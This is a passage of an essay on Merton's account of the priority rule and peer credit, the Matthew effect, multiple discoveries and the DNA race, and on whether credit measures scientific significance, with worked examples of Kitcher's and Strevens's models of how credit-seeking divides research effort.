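# The priority rule and peer credit as measures of scientific significance

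## Significance, credit and Merton's account of priority

The priority rule is the convention that all or nearly all credit for a scientific discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. This is peer credit, the recognition researchers give one another in the form of citations, journal acceptances, prizes, posts, and names attached to results. Robert K. Merton (1910–2003), an American sociologist at Columbia University, gave the name "reward system of science" to the institutions that grant this recognition in return for original contributions. He spent much of his career studying how that system works.

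Peer credit has also acquired a second use, as a measure of how much a result matters. Hiring committees, funders and, lately, engineers who train AI models use it this way, which is understandable because nobody has a better measure. But the reward system developed to settle who deserves credit for what, so it may not measure significance well. Whether it does depends on how scientists actually give credit, and Merton's account is still the place to start.

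### Why nobody can see significance in advance

Scientific significance is how much a result matters for understanding or practice, whether or not anyone has yet recognised it. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in peas in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until 1900. If significance were the same as recognition, his paper would have been unimportant for 34 years and then become important, even though its content had not changed.

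In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote that scientists look for plausibility, scientific value and originality when they judge a contribution. He divided scientific value into accuracy, importance to the wider system of theory, and the intrinsic interest of the subject matter. He gauged originality by how much a contribution surprises other scientists. Plausibility and originality conflict because the most surprising claims are often the least plausible, and a referee who insists on plausibility will lean towards orthodox work.

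In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguished practical from epistemic significance. A result has practical significance if it helps people do something they want to do, such as cure a disease or forecast a storm. It has epistemic significance if it helps answer questions they are curious about for their own sake. A dull technical question about one protein in one worm can have epistemic significance because it bears on how an egg becomes an animal. Kitcher argued that significance depends partly on human interests and changes with them, and he denied that nature alone determines which questions are important.

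A researcher choosing a problem can observe very little of this. She doesn't know whether she will get an answer or what it will be. She doesn't know what others will build on it, because they haven't done that work yet. She will never find out what she would have discovered if she had spent the same time on something else. So she has to guess, and her funders have to guess whether she is right.

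A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they can't measure directly. A chain of proxies links scientific significance to the data a computer can learn from. The closest to significance is expert judgement, in which people who know the field forecast what will matter. Peer credit is that judgement made public, but it also reflects other things, such as who got there first and who was already famous. A citation count is the part of credit that is easy to count. In his 1988 essay *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton treated citation counts as a crude index of how much scientists use each other's work. The last proxy in the chain is the training label, the value attached to each example from which an AI model learns, such as a mark for which of two papers drew more citations.

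Each step loses some information, and systematic errors are worse than random ones. If the errors in citation counts were random, a model trained on a million counts could average them out and estimate significance better than any single count does. Errors in the same direction don't average out, so if readers consistently over-cite famous laboratories, the model will learn to overrate those laboratories' work.

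Using a proxy can also make it less accurate. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975, is that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. When nothing depends on citations, an author has little reason to cite anything except work she used. Once jobs depend on them, she has a reason to cite herself, her friends and the editor. A critic of citation counts might therefore argue either that they never tracked significance well or that they did until people started aiming at them.

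### Why scientists fight over who was first

Merton's main paper on priority, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), starts from the embarrassing fact that many of the greatest scientists put a lot of energy into quarrels over who had discovered something first.

Isaac Newton developed his version of the calculus in the 1660s and kept it largely to himself. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed his own in the 1670s and published in 1684. Their quarrel came before the Royal Society in 1712, while Newton was its president. He packed the investigating committee with supporters, steered its work, and anonymously defended its verdict in print. In the 1780s Henry Cavendish, James Watt and Antoine Lavoisier all had some claim to the discovery that water is a compound and not an element, and their supporters were still arguing about it decades later. In June 1858 Charles Darwin, who had held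 back from publishing his theory of natural selection for some twenty years, received a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace containing much the same theory. The matter ended amicably, with a joint presentation to the Linnean Society, but it distressed Darwin. He told the botanist Joseph Hooker that he had supposed he "had a grand enough soul not to care", and found he was wrong.

Merton thought vanity was a poor explanation for priority disputes. Cavendish was painfully shy and Watt, in Merton's telling, unassertive, but other men of science dragged them into the water controversy. Vanity might account for Newton, but it doesn't explain why friends and bystanders, with no discovery of their own at stake, would get angry on a discoverer's behalf and often press the claim harder than the discoverer did. Scientists who were modest about everything else, including Darwin, also found that they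 minded terribly about priority.

People get angry on someone else's behalf when they think somebody has broken a rule, so Merton inferred a rule from such anger. Science as an institution exists to extend knowledge, so it values originality above nearly everything else, and a scientist shows that he has done his job by producing something new. He can't certify this himself, so other scientists do it by recognizing his work. *The reward system of science* (2017), a short overview of this framework, accordingly treats peer recognition as both researchers' motivation and the basis of their careers.

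Merton's earlier essay *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) points out that scientists who publish a finding give it away. Anyone may use it, and having a law named after them gives scientists no right to decide who applies it. The discoverer keeps only esteem. On this view, a priority dispute is about the only property a discoverer has, which makes its bitterness seem much less petty.

In the same passage, Merton claimed that if the institution works with "a modicum of efficiency", the esteem a scientist receives is "roughly commensurate with the significance" of what he has added to the common stock. Everything else here depends on that claim. Merton offered no measurement to support it, and in 1942 he could hardly have made one. But it is a factual claim, and if it is true, peer credit is a fair proxy for significance.

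Merton ranked the grades of this esteem in 1957. The few people at the top have an entire age named after them (Newtonian, Darwinian). Below them are the fathers of particular sciences, and then a much larger group with their names on a law, constant, effect or comet. Eponymy reaches only a small minority, so there are also Nobel Prizes, medals and academy fellowships. Most working scientists get none of these, and their only recognition is the respect of a few colleagues who have read their papers.

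These grades are less informative at the bottom than at the top. Having a prize is decent evidence of significance, but lacking one is almost no evidence of insignificance. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton recalled that the French Academy had only forty seats, which left Descartes, Pascal and Molière in what he called the "forty-first chair". Nobel Prizes also leave out important scientists. He judged that few had gone to inferior work, but Josiah Willard Gibbs, Dmitri Mendeleev and Oswald Avery never won one.

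Scientists are also supposed to be humble. Newton's line about standing on the shoulders of giants is the standard expression of this humility, yet he fought Leibniz over priority for the calculus. Merton argued in 1957 that this conflict is general. Scientists are expected to value originality, and therefore to want acknowledgement for it, but also to consider it unbecoming to want acknowledgement. As a result, they often say they don't care about priority and then write letter after letter about it. Darwin hated the idea of writing for priority but admitted that he would be vexed if anyone published his ideas before he did.

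Merton expected that if the reward for originality is large and most people can't reach it honestly, some will use other means. His 1957 paper lists the possible responses: inventing data, trimming data to look better, plagiarizing, falsely accusing others of plagiarism (which he thought much more common than actual plagiarism), publishing in bulk because that is easier than being original, and giving up. His 1942 essay was more optimistic. It described a virtual absence of fraud in science, which Merton attributed to rival experts checking each other's results, since he saw no evidence that scientists are unusually honest. But it also mentioned cliques and streams of trivial papers as ways to get ahead. These are the obvious ways to inflate a citation count, and checking results won't catch them because neither involves a false statement about nature.

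### The four norms, and scientists who don't follow them

Merton added the originality norm to four others, which he had set out in 1942 as the ethos of science. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Nazi race laws, for example, had no bearing on whether the Haber process makes ammonia. "Communism", which he put in quotation marks, is the common ownership of findings, and it forbids secrecy. Disinterestedness means that the institution punishes scientists for bending results to suit themselves, so even those without noble motives have a selfish reason to behave. Organised scepticism means withholding belief until the evidence is in, including on subjects that churches and governments would prefer to leave alone.

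Credit would track significance only if scientists followed all four of Merton's norms. Findings have to be public, because peers can't assess what they haven't seen. Peers have to check the findings, and do so without regard to the author's name or nationality. The author also has to have reported what really happened.

The main objection to Merton's norms is that scientists don't follow them and don't even think they should. Ian Mitroff, a specialist in organisations, repeatedly interviewed 42 scientists studying the Apollo lunar samples over about three and a half years, and published the results in 1974. He found them passionately attached to their own hypotheses and willing to defend that attachment. Several told him that the disinterested scientist was a myth for schoolchildren, and the colleagues they rated as most committed to pet theories included some they also rated among the best.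 Mitroff concluded that each norm has a counter-norm that also has some force. Under these counter-norms, scientists should judge work partly by who did it, keep their results to themselves until they are ready, care which way the answer comes out, and hold on to their theories when others doubt them. The last of these matters because a scientist who dropped every idea at the first bad result would make no progress.

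Merton's framework allows a reply, the core of which he had written three decades earlier. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a patriotic manifesto, and scientists on both sides of the war began dismissing enemy research as biased and dishonest, which plainly breached universalism. But Merton noticed that the insult only works if national bias is a fault, so each side was appealing to the norm while breaking it. A norm is a standard people use to judge one another, so it can survive a great deal of bad behaviour, as the rule against lying does.

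This reply works against anyone who just lists violations, but only partly against Mitroff. If both obeying and breaking a norm confirm it, it is hard to say what would count against it. The natural answer is open violation without shame, which is roughly what Mitroff reported. His sample was small and unusual, and the interviews can't establish how typical these scientists were, but openly defending a violation is different from hypocrisy.

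This does less damage to the account of priority than to the four norms, since scientists who badly want to be first can be expected to keep their work secret before publication. It does weaken the claim that esteem is commensurate with significance, because that claim depended on scientists judging each other impersonally.

### Discoveries that several people make

The disputes also show that scientists repeatedly make the same discoveries. A multiple discovery is one that two or more researchers or groups make independently, sometimes in the same month and sometimes decades apart. By 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, put the historical total in the thousands and gave the usual explanation, that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough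 people are paying attention to a problem, someone is almost bound to solve it. He added that this explanation was itself a multiple discovery, which people had been remaking for at least a century and a half without developing it further.

Merton's own version was stronger. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) argued that the discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining, and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, most apparent singletons are discoveries that other scientists were also pursuing until they heard the result. One supporting argument is that scientists behave as though somebody is right behind them, and their anxiety about priority would make little sense otherwise. The historian John Hedley Brooke counted this argument among the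 more plausible.

That argument shows that scientists believe they have rivals, but they may be wrong. The claim also depends heavily on the words "in principle", which let any singleton count as a multiple that somebody forestalled. A list of 150 multiples, or of thousands, doesn't show what share of all discoveries are multiples. The weaker claim, that multiples are common and that many winners had someone close behind, seems safe enough.

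Even the weaker claim has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose Wallace would have given the world natural selection without Darwin. Then Darwin's priority did not make the difference between having the theory and not having it. It made the difference between having it then and having it slightly later, plus everything in *On the Origin of Species* that Wallace would not have written. The credit Darwin received corresponds to the importance of the theory, which is vastly greater. So even when the priority rule works perfectly, credit measures how much the result matters, and it says little about how much the person mattered to our having it. (Why a community might sensibly pay winners this way is a question that the philosopher Michael Strevens later took up.)

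Merton thought great scientists mattered even though others often made the same discoveries. His 1968 paper reports that Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and that it took 30 other people to contribute what he had contributed alone. On this account, a genius does work that would otherwise take many scientists, and Merton thought that having one person do it made a real difference to science. Duplication is also useful, because if one report of a finding goes unnoticed in an obscure journal, another may still reach readers.

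### The Matthew effect

When two people make the same discovery, the better-known one tends to get more than a fair share of the credit. This is an example of the Matthew effect, the tendency of already eminent scientists to receive more credit than others for comparable work. The name comes from the line in Matthew's gospel about giving to those who have and taking from those who have not.

The evidence in Merton's 1968 paper comes mostly from interviews that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman conducted with American Nobel laureates. They repeatedly told her that they got too much credit, both for joint papers and for multiple discoveries. One said that people remember the name they know and forget the others. A physicist recalled that as a young man he had watched a famous colleague get the praise for something he had also worked out. Now that he was famous himself, he suspected he was getting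 credit for other people's ideas. These complaints are harder to discount than complaints from unsuccessful scientists would be, because the laureates benefited from the extra credit.

"The Matthew Effect in Science" is an example of its own thesis that eminent scientists get disproportionate credit for shared work. Merton published it under his name alone, and it has made him famous among people who have never heard of Harriet Zuckerman. He later conceded, in a note he repeated in 1988, that he had drawn on her material so heavily that the paper should have appeared under both names.

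The numbers in the 1968 paper are weaker evidence than the testimony. Jonathan and Stephen Cole, two sociologists who worked with Merton, scored how visible physicists were to their national community: 85 for Nobel laureates, 72 for other members of the National Academy of Sciences, 38 for holders of lesser awards, and 17 for physicists with no awards. Laureates may be more visible because their physics is better. Merton called these figures tangential because they cover each physicist's whole output, not the reception of comparable papers.

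A later and cleaner comparison comes from two papers that the geneticists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published back to back in the same journal in 1966. The work was fully joint, and Hubby's name came first on one paper and Lewontin's on the other. Merton reports that the paper with Lewontin's name first collected about 525 citations, against about 310 for the other. Lewontin was much better known to population geneticists, and both men thought this a clear case of the Matthew effect. It may be, but the papers also differed in content. Hubby's described a method, while Lewontin's reported findings from natural populations, which population geneticists had an obvious reason to cite.

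Readers who choose papers by their authors' names also have a case, because nobody can read everything published in their field. According to surveys in the 1968 paper, any one chemist read about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, and about half the research reports in psychology's core journals reached one per cent of psychologists or fewer. Psychologists chose between 15 and 23 per cent of what they read by looking at the author. This is a reasonable shortcut if eminent scientists choose better problems, as the laureates were convinced they did. Almost all of them told Zuckerman that what counted most in their work was a sense of taste for important problems, and that they had picked it up from their teachers. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young researchers under other laureates, which fits the inheritance of connections just as well as the inheritance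 of taste.

Judging papers by their authors' reputations is self-reinforcing. Readers expect a Fermi paper to be important, so they read it carefully and get more out of it, which makes it more important. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Reputation also affects resources. Six American universities produced 22 per cent of the country's doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of the PhDs who went on to win Nobel Prizes. Their existing reputations had brought them the most money and the best students. Some of the extra prizes may be misplaced credit, but many must reflect better work that earlier credit had made possible. A correlation between credit and significance therefore can't show on its own whether the credit recognised the significance or helped to produce it.

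### Three tests for a measure of significance

If correlation isn't enough to validate a citation count, a journal's rank or a trained model as a measure of significance, each needs a stricter test. The cases that follow use three tests to sort the evidence. These are a working device for these cases, and neither Merton nor anyone else proposed them as a set.

A measure passes the prediction test if it predicts something besides more credit. The Coles' visibility scores wouldn't pass, because they show that scientists with awards are well known, which is one form of recognition predicting another. A measure does better if it predicts which results other laboratories can repeat, which drugs work in patients, or which methods engineers adopt regardless of who gets the citation. Even these outcomes aren't entirely independent of fame, which can help a drug get into a trial, though it can't make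 the drug work.

The prestige test changes the signals of status around a piece of research, such as the author's name, the university or the journal, while keeping the research the same. A measure of the research itself should not change. Lord Rayleigh's name was once accidentally left off a manuscript he had sent to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, and the committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the members learned who had written it, they decided that it had merit. Merton, who retold the story, admitted that next to nothing was known about how often this happens. A measure that fails the prestige test is partly measuring reputation, though it may still be useful because reputations carry information.

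The divergence test checks whether a measure followed credit or significance in cases where the two are known to have differed. Mendel is the usual example, but John James Waterston is a better one because an expert's verdict on his work was put in writing. The Royal Society rejected his 1845 paper on the motion of molecules in gases, now a classic of the kinetic theory, as "nothing but nonsense". Rayleigh found it in the Society's archives and had it published in 1892. The test also works in the other direction, on celebrated results that later proved wrong. It has one weakness that more cases won't fix. Historians know about Waterston because somebody eventually gave him credit, and they can't include an equally good paper that nobody ever went back to.

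## The race for the structure of DNA: how the priority rule divides effort

In the autumn of 1951 the American biologist James Watson and the English physicist Francis Crick began trying to find the structure of DNA at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. They built scale models based on what chemists knew about how the atoms could fit together. At King's College London, Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins were studying the same molecule by X-ray crystallography, firing X-rays at a sample and inferring the arrangement of its atoms from the pattern on the film. Franklin and Wilkins got on badly and worked separately. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, was the rival everyone feared, but early in 1953 he published an incorrect structure with three strands.

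Wilkins showed Watson one of the best X-ray pictures from King's, Photograph 51, without asking Franklin, and Crick saw a report that contained her measurements. Watson and Crick published the double helix in *Nature* that April and shared the 1962 Nobel Prize with Wilkins. Franklin had died in 1958. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Winner take all science* that if Watson and Crick had never worked on the problem, Pauling, Franklin or somebody else would soon have published the right structure. So DNA raises the same puzzle about credit as the case of Darwin and Wallace.

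Watson's memoir, *The Double Helix* (1968), shocked many readers by describing the search for DNA's structure as a race, including the toast he and Crick drank to Pauling's failure. Some reviewers decided that modern competition had produced a new kind of scientist. Merton (1970), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, replied that this kind of scientist had existed for at least three centuries. In the eighteenth century, for example, the Russian Academy of Sciences cancelled a meeting after lightning killed a colleague of the chemist Mikhail Lomonosov. Lomonosov asked to present his paper on electricity anyway, in case it lost its novelty.

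Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had also studied 264 multiple discoveries and found that priority fights were becoming rarer. Scientists fought strenuously over priority in 92 per cent of the cases from before 1700, 72 per cent of those from the eighteenth century and 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth. Merton argued that scientists had learned to expect rivals and so were slower to suspect theft. The figures cover only disputes after a discovery, though, and scientists may have raced harder while quarrelling less.

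### Why back the method that will probably fail?

Merton showed that racing is normal, but not whether it helps science. Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that it can, because it affects the division of cognitive labour, which is how a community's researchers spread themselves over competing problems, methods or theories.

Kitcher's main example is a thinly disguised version of the DNA race. Some chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule (VIM). They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models, and everybody agrees that crystallography gives any one chemist the better chance. Being rational, they all choose crystallography. Kitcher writes that they "are still working on the problem," because in his story only model-building could have solved it.

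A method's chance of success doesn't keep growing in proportion to the number of people working on it. Kitcher describes each method by a return function, which gives the probability that it delivers the answer if n people use it. The function starts at zero, rises with n and levels off at a ceiling that represents how promising the method is when labour is no constraint. Once the better method is near its ceiling, another researcher adds almost nothing to its chance of success but might add a lot to that of the worse one.

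An invented example, with simpler functions than Kitcher's, shows how this works. There are 20 scientists and two methods. Method A succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n+2) if n people use it, so its chance of success is 0.2 with one person, 0.5 with ten, and always below 0.6. Method B succeeds with probability 0.3m/(m+2) if m people use it, which is half A's chance for a team of the same size. At most one method can work (Kitcher also assumes this, to simplify the algebra), so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

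If all 20 use A, that chance is 0.545. If one of them moves to B, A's chance falls by less than 0.003 and B's rises by 0.1, so the total rises to 0.643. The best split, 12 on A and 8 on B, gives a total of 0.754.

Kitcher's high-minded scientists won't divide themselves this way, because each wants to use the method that yields the answer. Even if a scientist knows that the other 19 are using method A, she will join them, since A has a 0.545 chance of success with her on it and method B has only a 0.1 chance with her working on it alone. The others reason the same way, so all 20 choose A.

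Now suppose they care only about winning a prize. Kitcher assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to get the prize, which on average is the same as splitting the credit equally within the winning team. With all 20 on method A, each has a chance of 0.545/20, or about 0.027. A scientist who switches alone to method B raises her chance to 0.1, so one does, and others follow until 14 people are on A and 6 on B. Each of the 20 then has a chance of 0.0375, and nobody gains by switching again, because moving from A to B would lower that chance to 0.033 and moving from B to A would lower it to 0.035. The community's chance of success is now 0.750, very close to the best possible.

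This division of effort isn't quite the best, because a scientist who joins a team takes part of her chance at the prize from her teammates. The fourteenth person on team A gets a 0.0375 chance of the prize but raises the team's chance of success by only 0.005. As the seventh person on team B, she would have raised that team's chance by 0.008. Too many people therefore stay on A, the favourite.

Credit-seeking also deserves less praise than the increase from 0.545 to 0.750 suggests. Assigning ten scientists to each method, regardless of which is better, also gives 0.750. Nearly all of the gain comes from spreading scientists across methods, and any motive that does this would work. Kitcher makes a similar point, listing stubbornness, national loyalty and devotion to political causes among the traits that might help.

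### When selfishness isn't enough

In Kitcher's simplest case, a method with n workers has a chance of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its ceiling and k measures how quickly it responds to extra workers. The best number of workers for the better method is half the workforce plus ln(p₁/p₂)/2k. Splitting up is therefore right when the workforce is large, the methods respond quickly or their ceilings are close together. If both methods respond quickly, prize-seekers divide themselves between the two roughly in proportion to the ceilings.

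The outcome is worse if a method needs a critical mass. Suppose B has no chance of success until three people are working on it. Anyone who left A by themselves would get nothing, so the selfish scientists all stay there, just as the high-minded ones did. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can tell others what to work on. If she takes two students with her to B, the three of them have a 0.18 chance of success, or 0.06 each, which is more than double what they had on A. Others will then join them voluntarily. Kitcher presents this as an argument for a little local autocracy, though it works only if the laboratory head wants to leave the crowd.

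One objection is that scientists don't have to work on the method they think is most promising. All the chemists could agree that crystallography is more promising while some of them built models anyway. Kitcher answers that a scientist who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to do this, since working on the less promising method will probably leave her with more false beliefs. She has a reason only if she wants the community to find the truth, whoever finds it.

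I think that is right, but it narrows the claim. Scientists who wanted the community to succeed, and who knew the numbers, would choose the 12 and 8 split and do better than the prize-seekers. Scientists crowd together when each wants to be right personally. So Kitcher's argument shows that selfishness can substitute for a demanding kind of altruism, which he doubts real people have.

Kitcher extends the argument from methods to theories, where scientists are uncertain which one is true. In 1774 nearly all European chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and by 1804 Lavoisier's chemistry had replaced this theory. If the evidence had shifted at noon one day from a probability of 0.51 for phlogiston to 0.51 against it, and every chemist had changed sides at once, anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted a few of them to be slower. Similarly, he thinks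 geology was better off because Alexander du Toit kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that nothing could move a continent.

His condition for dividing the labour between two theories is pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁. Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current difficulties if enough people work on it. Having everyone work on the true theory from the start has value u₁, and settling the matter by trying both has a smaller value, u₂. If q₁ is 0.51, q₂ is 0.49 and p is 0.5, dividing the labour is better as long as u₂ is more than 4 per cent of u₁. The selfish motive in this version is the wish to be remembered as an early champion of the winning theory.

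### Why the runner-up gets nothing

None of this explains the priority rule. If only one method can work, the other never produces a runner-up, so rewarding only the first success has the same effect as rewarding any success. Michael Strevens addresses the rule itself in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats every scheme of scientific rewards as a way to allocate resources among research programmes, and judges each scheme by how much society benefits from the allocation.

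He compares three schemes. The first rewards each scientist for her marginal contribution, the amount by which she raises her programme's chance of success. The second rewards scientists if their programme reaches the goal, even if a rival programme has reached it too. The third, the priority rule, rewards them only if their programme reaches it first.

Strevens's argument depends on the premise that a second success in science usually adds little. Once chemists know the structure of DNA, a team that finds it again adds hardly anything to their knowledge. A programme's success therefore benefits society only if the other programmes fail or finish later, so a good scheme should discount each programme by the likelihood that a rival makes it redundant. The discount is heavier for a less promising programme, since its rival is more likely to succeed. Strevens concludes that the priority rule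 applies this discount to researchers' expected rewards and so moves some of them towards the more promising programme. This explains why a near miss earns nothing, however hard the loser worked, because rewarding the loser would attract people to work that is likely to be redundant.

*The Function of Prizes*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that prizes meant as incentives should go to neither of two simultaneous discoverers, because if either had been absent, the other would still have produced the result. In 1949, for example, the mathematicians Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős were both involved in finding a strikingly simple proof, and Selberg published first. But scientists choose their problems before they know who else will succeed. If every discovery with a close second went unrewarded, nobody would enter a race, even one in which all the other entrants would fail. Strevens's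 argument concerns this initial choice, so it can justify giving Darwin full credit even though Wallace was close behind.

We can test the result by assuming that methods A and B in the example succeed or fail independently. Both may then work, in which case a coin toss decides who was first. The community now wants to maximise the chance that at least one method works.

| What the scientists are paid for | On A | On B | Chance that at least one method works |
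|---|---|---|---|
| No prize, everyone picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 0.5455 |
| Being on any successful team, equal shares | 14 | 6 | 0.6319 |
| Being on the first successful team, equal shares | 15 | 5 | 0.6303 |
| What each adds to her team's chance of success | 12 | 8 | 0.6309 |
| What each adds to her team's chance of being first | 13 | 7 | 0.6320 |
| The best possible split | 13 | 7 | 0.6320 |

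With equal shares, the priority rule does slightly worse than rewarding every successful team. As explained earlier, equal shares already keep too many people on the favourite, and rewarding only the first team to succeed adds one more.

Strevens's favourable verdict is restored if scientists are rewarded according to what they add. Rewarding them for what they add to their team's chance of success puts 12 on A and 8 on B, which is one too few on A. Rewarding them for what they add to its chance of being first puts 13 on A and 7 on B, which is exactly right. An extra worker on A helps society only if B fails, so her contribution should be weighted by 1 − p(B). The priority rule weights it by 1 − p(B)/2, because she is also rewarded in half of the cases where both teams succeed. This is only half the correction society needs, but it is enough with these numbers because workers can't be divided.

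So the verdict holds only if the methods are independent, a second success is worthless, and credit follows marginal contribution. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, describe scientists in both Kitcher's and Strevens's models as working out their marginal contributions, although Kitcher's rule gives every member of the team an equal chance of credit. Neither rule describes real credit well. Nobel committees can name at most three people, and Merton found that readers tend to remember the name they already knew.

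Every prize scheme in the table comes within 0.002 of the best split, so the choice among them hardly matters in this example, although it matters a great deal that scientists spread out. Other return functions could produce larger gaps, but anyone defending the priority rule over its alternatives has to show that real research has such functions, and nobody has measured them.

In 1994, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David proposed that the rule serves a different function, which is to give scientists a reason to publish as soon as possible. Strevens mentions their proposal in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). Merton's lecture gives an example from the 1660s, when many men of science kept their findings secret for fear of theft. Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the *Philosophical Transactions*, persuaded the anxious chemist Robert Boyle to submit papers by promising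 that quick printing would secure his claim. The proposal explains why scientists disclose their findings, but not why second place should get nothing, since a reward that shrank with every week's delay would also make people hurry. The incentive also applies only to finished results. Until she has them, a scientist who wants to be first has every reason to keep her data to herself.

This matters for the DNA case because model-building there relied on crystallography. Watson and Crick needed the measurements from King's College, and Merton describes them getting data from "sometimes reluctant, sometimes inadvertent collaborators". In the model, however, crystallographers add nothing to the model-builders' chances of success. If Franklin and Wilkins had guarded their results as well as the priority rule encouraged them to, model-building would have been a much worse method.

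Nobody designed the priority rule to divide scientists among research projects. Strevens explains its origin by treating it as one instance of a wider social practice of giving prestige in return for benefits. In a 2006 paper, *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, he used the same idea to argue that the extra credit famous scientists get is fair, because people trust a result more when it has a famous name on it, and so the result does more good. This argument works if famous scientists have earned the extra trust, but otherwise it justifies giving them credit just for being believed.

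### Do scientists know the odds?

The prize-seekers in the example know both return functions and how many people are working on each method. Kitcher admits that this is an idealisation, but says it is only a more precise version of judgements scientists really make, such as the feeling that a method is overcrowded.

Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that research projects have objective chances of success at all. A project happens only once, so its chance of success can't be a frequency. They argue that it can't be an intrinsic property of the project either, because chemists working with phlogiston had no chance of finding the real principles of combustion, and the biologists who took DNA to be the molecule of heredity were always going to be right. That leaves scientists' own estimates, and there is little reason to expect these to agree. Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that scientists usually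 know how many others are working on each project, though they accept that the DNA race was small enough for this. In their simulations, scientists drifted towards the easier project when they didn't know the chances of success, or when they didn't know how many others were working on each project.

The example also shows how much a shared mistake can reduce the community's chance of success. In the version where only one method can work, if everyone puts B's ceiling at 0.1 when it is really 0.3, only 1 of the 20 prize-seekers works on B, and the chance of success drops from 0.750 to 0.643. If they put the ceiling below about 0.08, nobody tries B and the chance is back at 0.545. So credit draws people to methods that their colleagues consider unlikely to work, but not to methods that their colleagues consider hopeless. Continental drift looked close to hopeless in the 1930s, and anyone who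 kept working on it then was probably not motivated by the odds of winning a prize.

In a 2013 paper on herding, Strevens concedes that the rule can go wrong in ways like this. He defines herding as one research programme ending up with many more researchers than is optimal. Crowding does put off newcomers, but this may only limit the damage. If scientists favour one programme out of proportion to its merits, it will still attract too many researchers.

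Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science shape the distribution of researchers, alongside something like an invisible hand. Strevens notes that the US National Science Foundation runs programmes to draw people into neglected areas, and that grants determine which junior posts exist. He thinks the foundation's power over who works on what is still tiny compared with that of an imaginary superintendent who could assign every scientist to a project. But the more funders influence who works on what, the less a good distribution can be credited to the priority rule.

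### Is a second success really worthless?

Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell at once whether an answer is right. Strevens's premise depends on a similar assumption, because if the first result might be wrong, a second team that gets the same result gives people a reason to believe it.

When Watson and Crick published the double helix, they wrote that it was unproved until someone had checked it against more exact results, and they referred readers to the papers from King's in the same issue of *Nature*. The King's team had lost the race, but it had supplied much of the evidence for the structure.

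Strevens allows for cases in which a second success has some value, as when two cures for one disease help partly different patients. In the example with independent methods, if a second success were worth as much as the first, the best split would be 12 and 8. The priority rule with equal shares gives 15 and 5, so the community's loss would be about six times as large as before, though still small. A larger problem, which the model leaves out, is that scientists have little reason to try to confirm results if confirmation earns no credit.

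*eLife* and the PLoS journals began offering "scoop protection", which lets scientists who lose a race publish findings identical to ones already in print, according to Springer Nature Communities' *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* Even without such policies, the loser usually gets something. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2020) found that races in structural biology are not winner-take-all. This is a problem for an explanation of why runners-up get nothing, although rewarding them may be good for science.

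### Who decides what the prize is for?

In the models, everybody also knows the size of the prize. In practice, scientists work for years without knowing how their colleagues will value the answer. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, an essay in *eLife*, separates the disclosure of a discovery, which happens on a particular date, from its validation by other scientists, which can take any length of time and often takes longest for the most novel work. A researcher who needs a job in three years will give less weight to a prize that may arrive in twenty, so the incentive is weakest for the most surprising work.

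The size of the prize makes no difference to Kitcher's result. A scientist choosing between A and B compares her chances of winning the same prize, so its value cancels out. Fourteen people will use A and six will use B whether the molecule is DNA or one of no importance. Kitcher made the goal's importance part of its name. He left the question of how scientists are divided between fields as a further problem, remarking that self-interest might help there too but that retraining is hard.

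If scientists do choose between goals, the credit for each goal has to match its value. Suppose that two unrelated problems each have a chance of 0.6n/(n+2) of being solved by n people. One is valuable, and the other is worthless but carries twice the credit. Of 20 scientists seeking credit, 14 will work on the worthless problem and 6 on the valuable one, following the same reasoning that served the community well before. The chance of solving the valuable problem is then 0.45, compared with 0.545 if all 20 worked on it.

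Kitcher and Strevens show that if credit already goes to the goals that matter, competition for it can spread researchers sensibly over the ways of reaching them. Their arguments depend on Merton's claim that esteem is roughly commensurate with significance but don't establish it, so they can't be used to show that peer credit measures significance.

Success in the DNA race depended a good deal on choosing the goal. Oswald Avery and his colleagues had published evidence in 1944 that genes are made of DNA, but in 1951 many biologists still expected genes to be made of protein. Only a handful of people were in the race, and one of the things Merton picked out of Watson's memoir was "an unfailing sense for the key problem".

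## Simulated communities of credit-seeking scientists

The scientists in Kitcher's and Strevens's models know every method's odds of success before they start. Agent-based models drop this assumption. They are computer simulations in which many simple decision-makers (agents) each follow a rule using only local information, and the modeller records what the whole community achieves.

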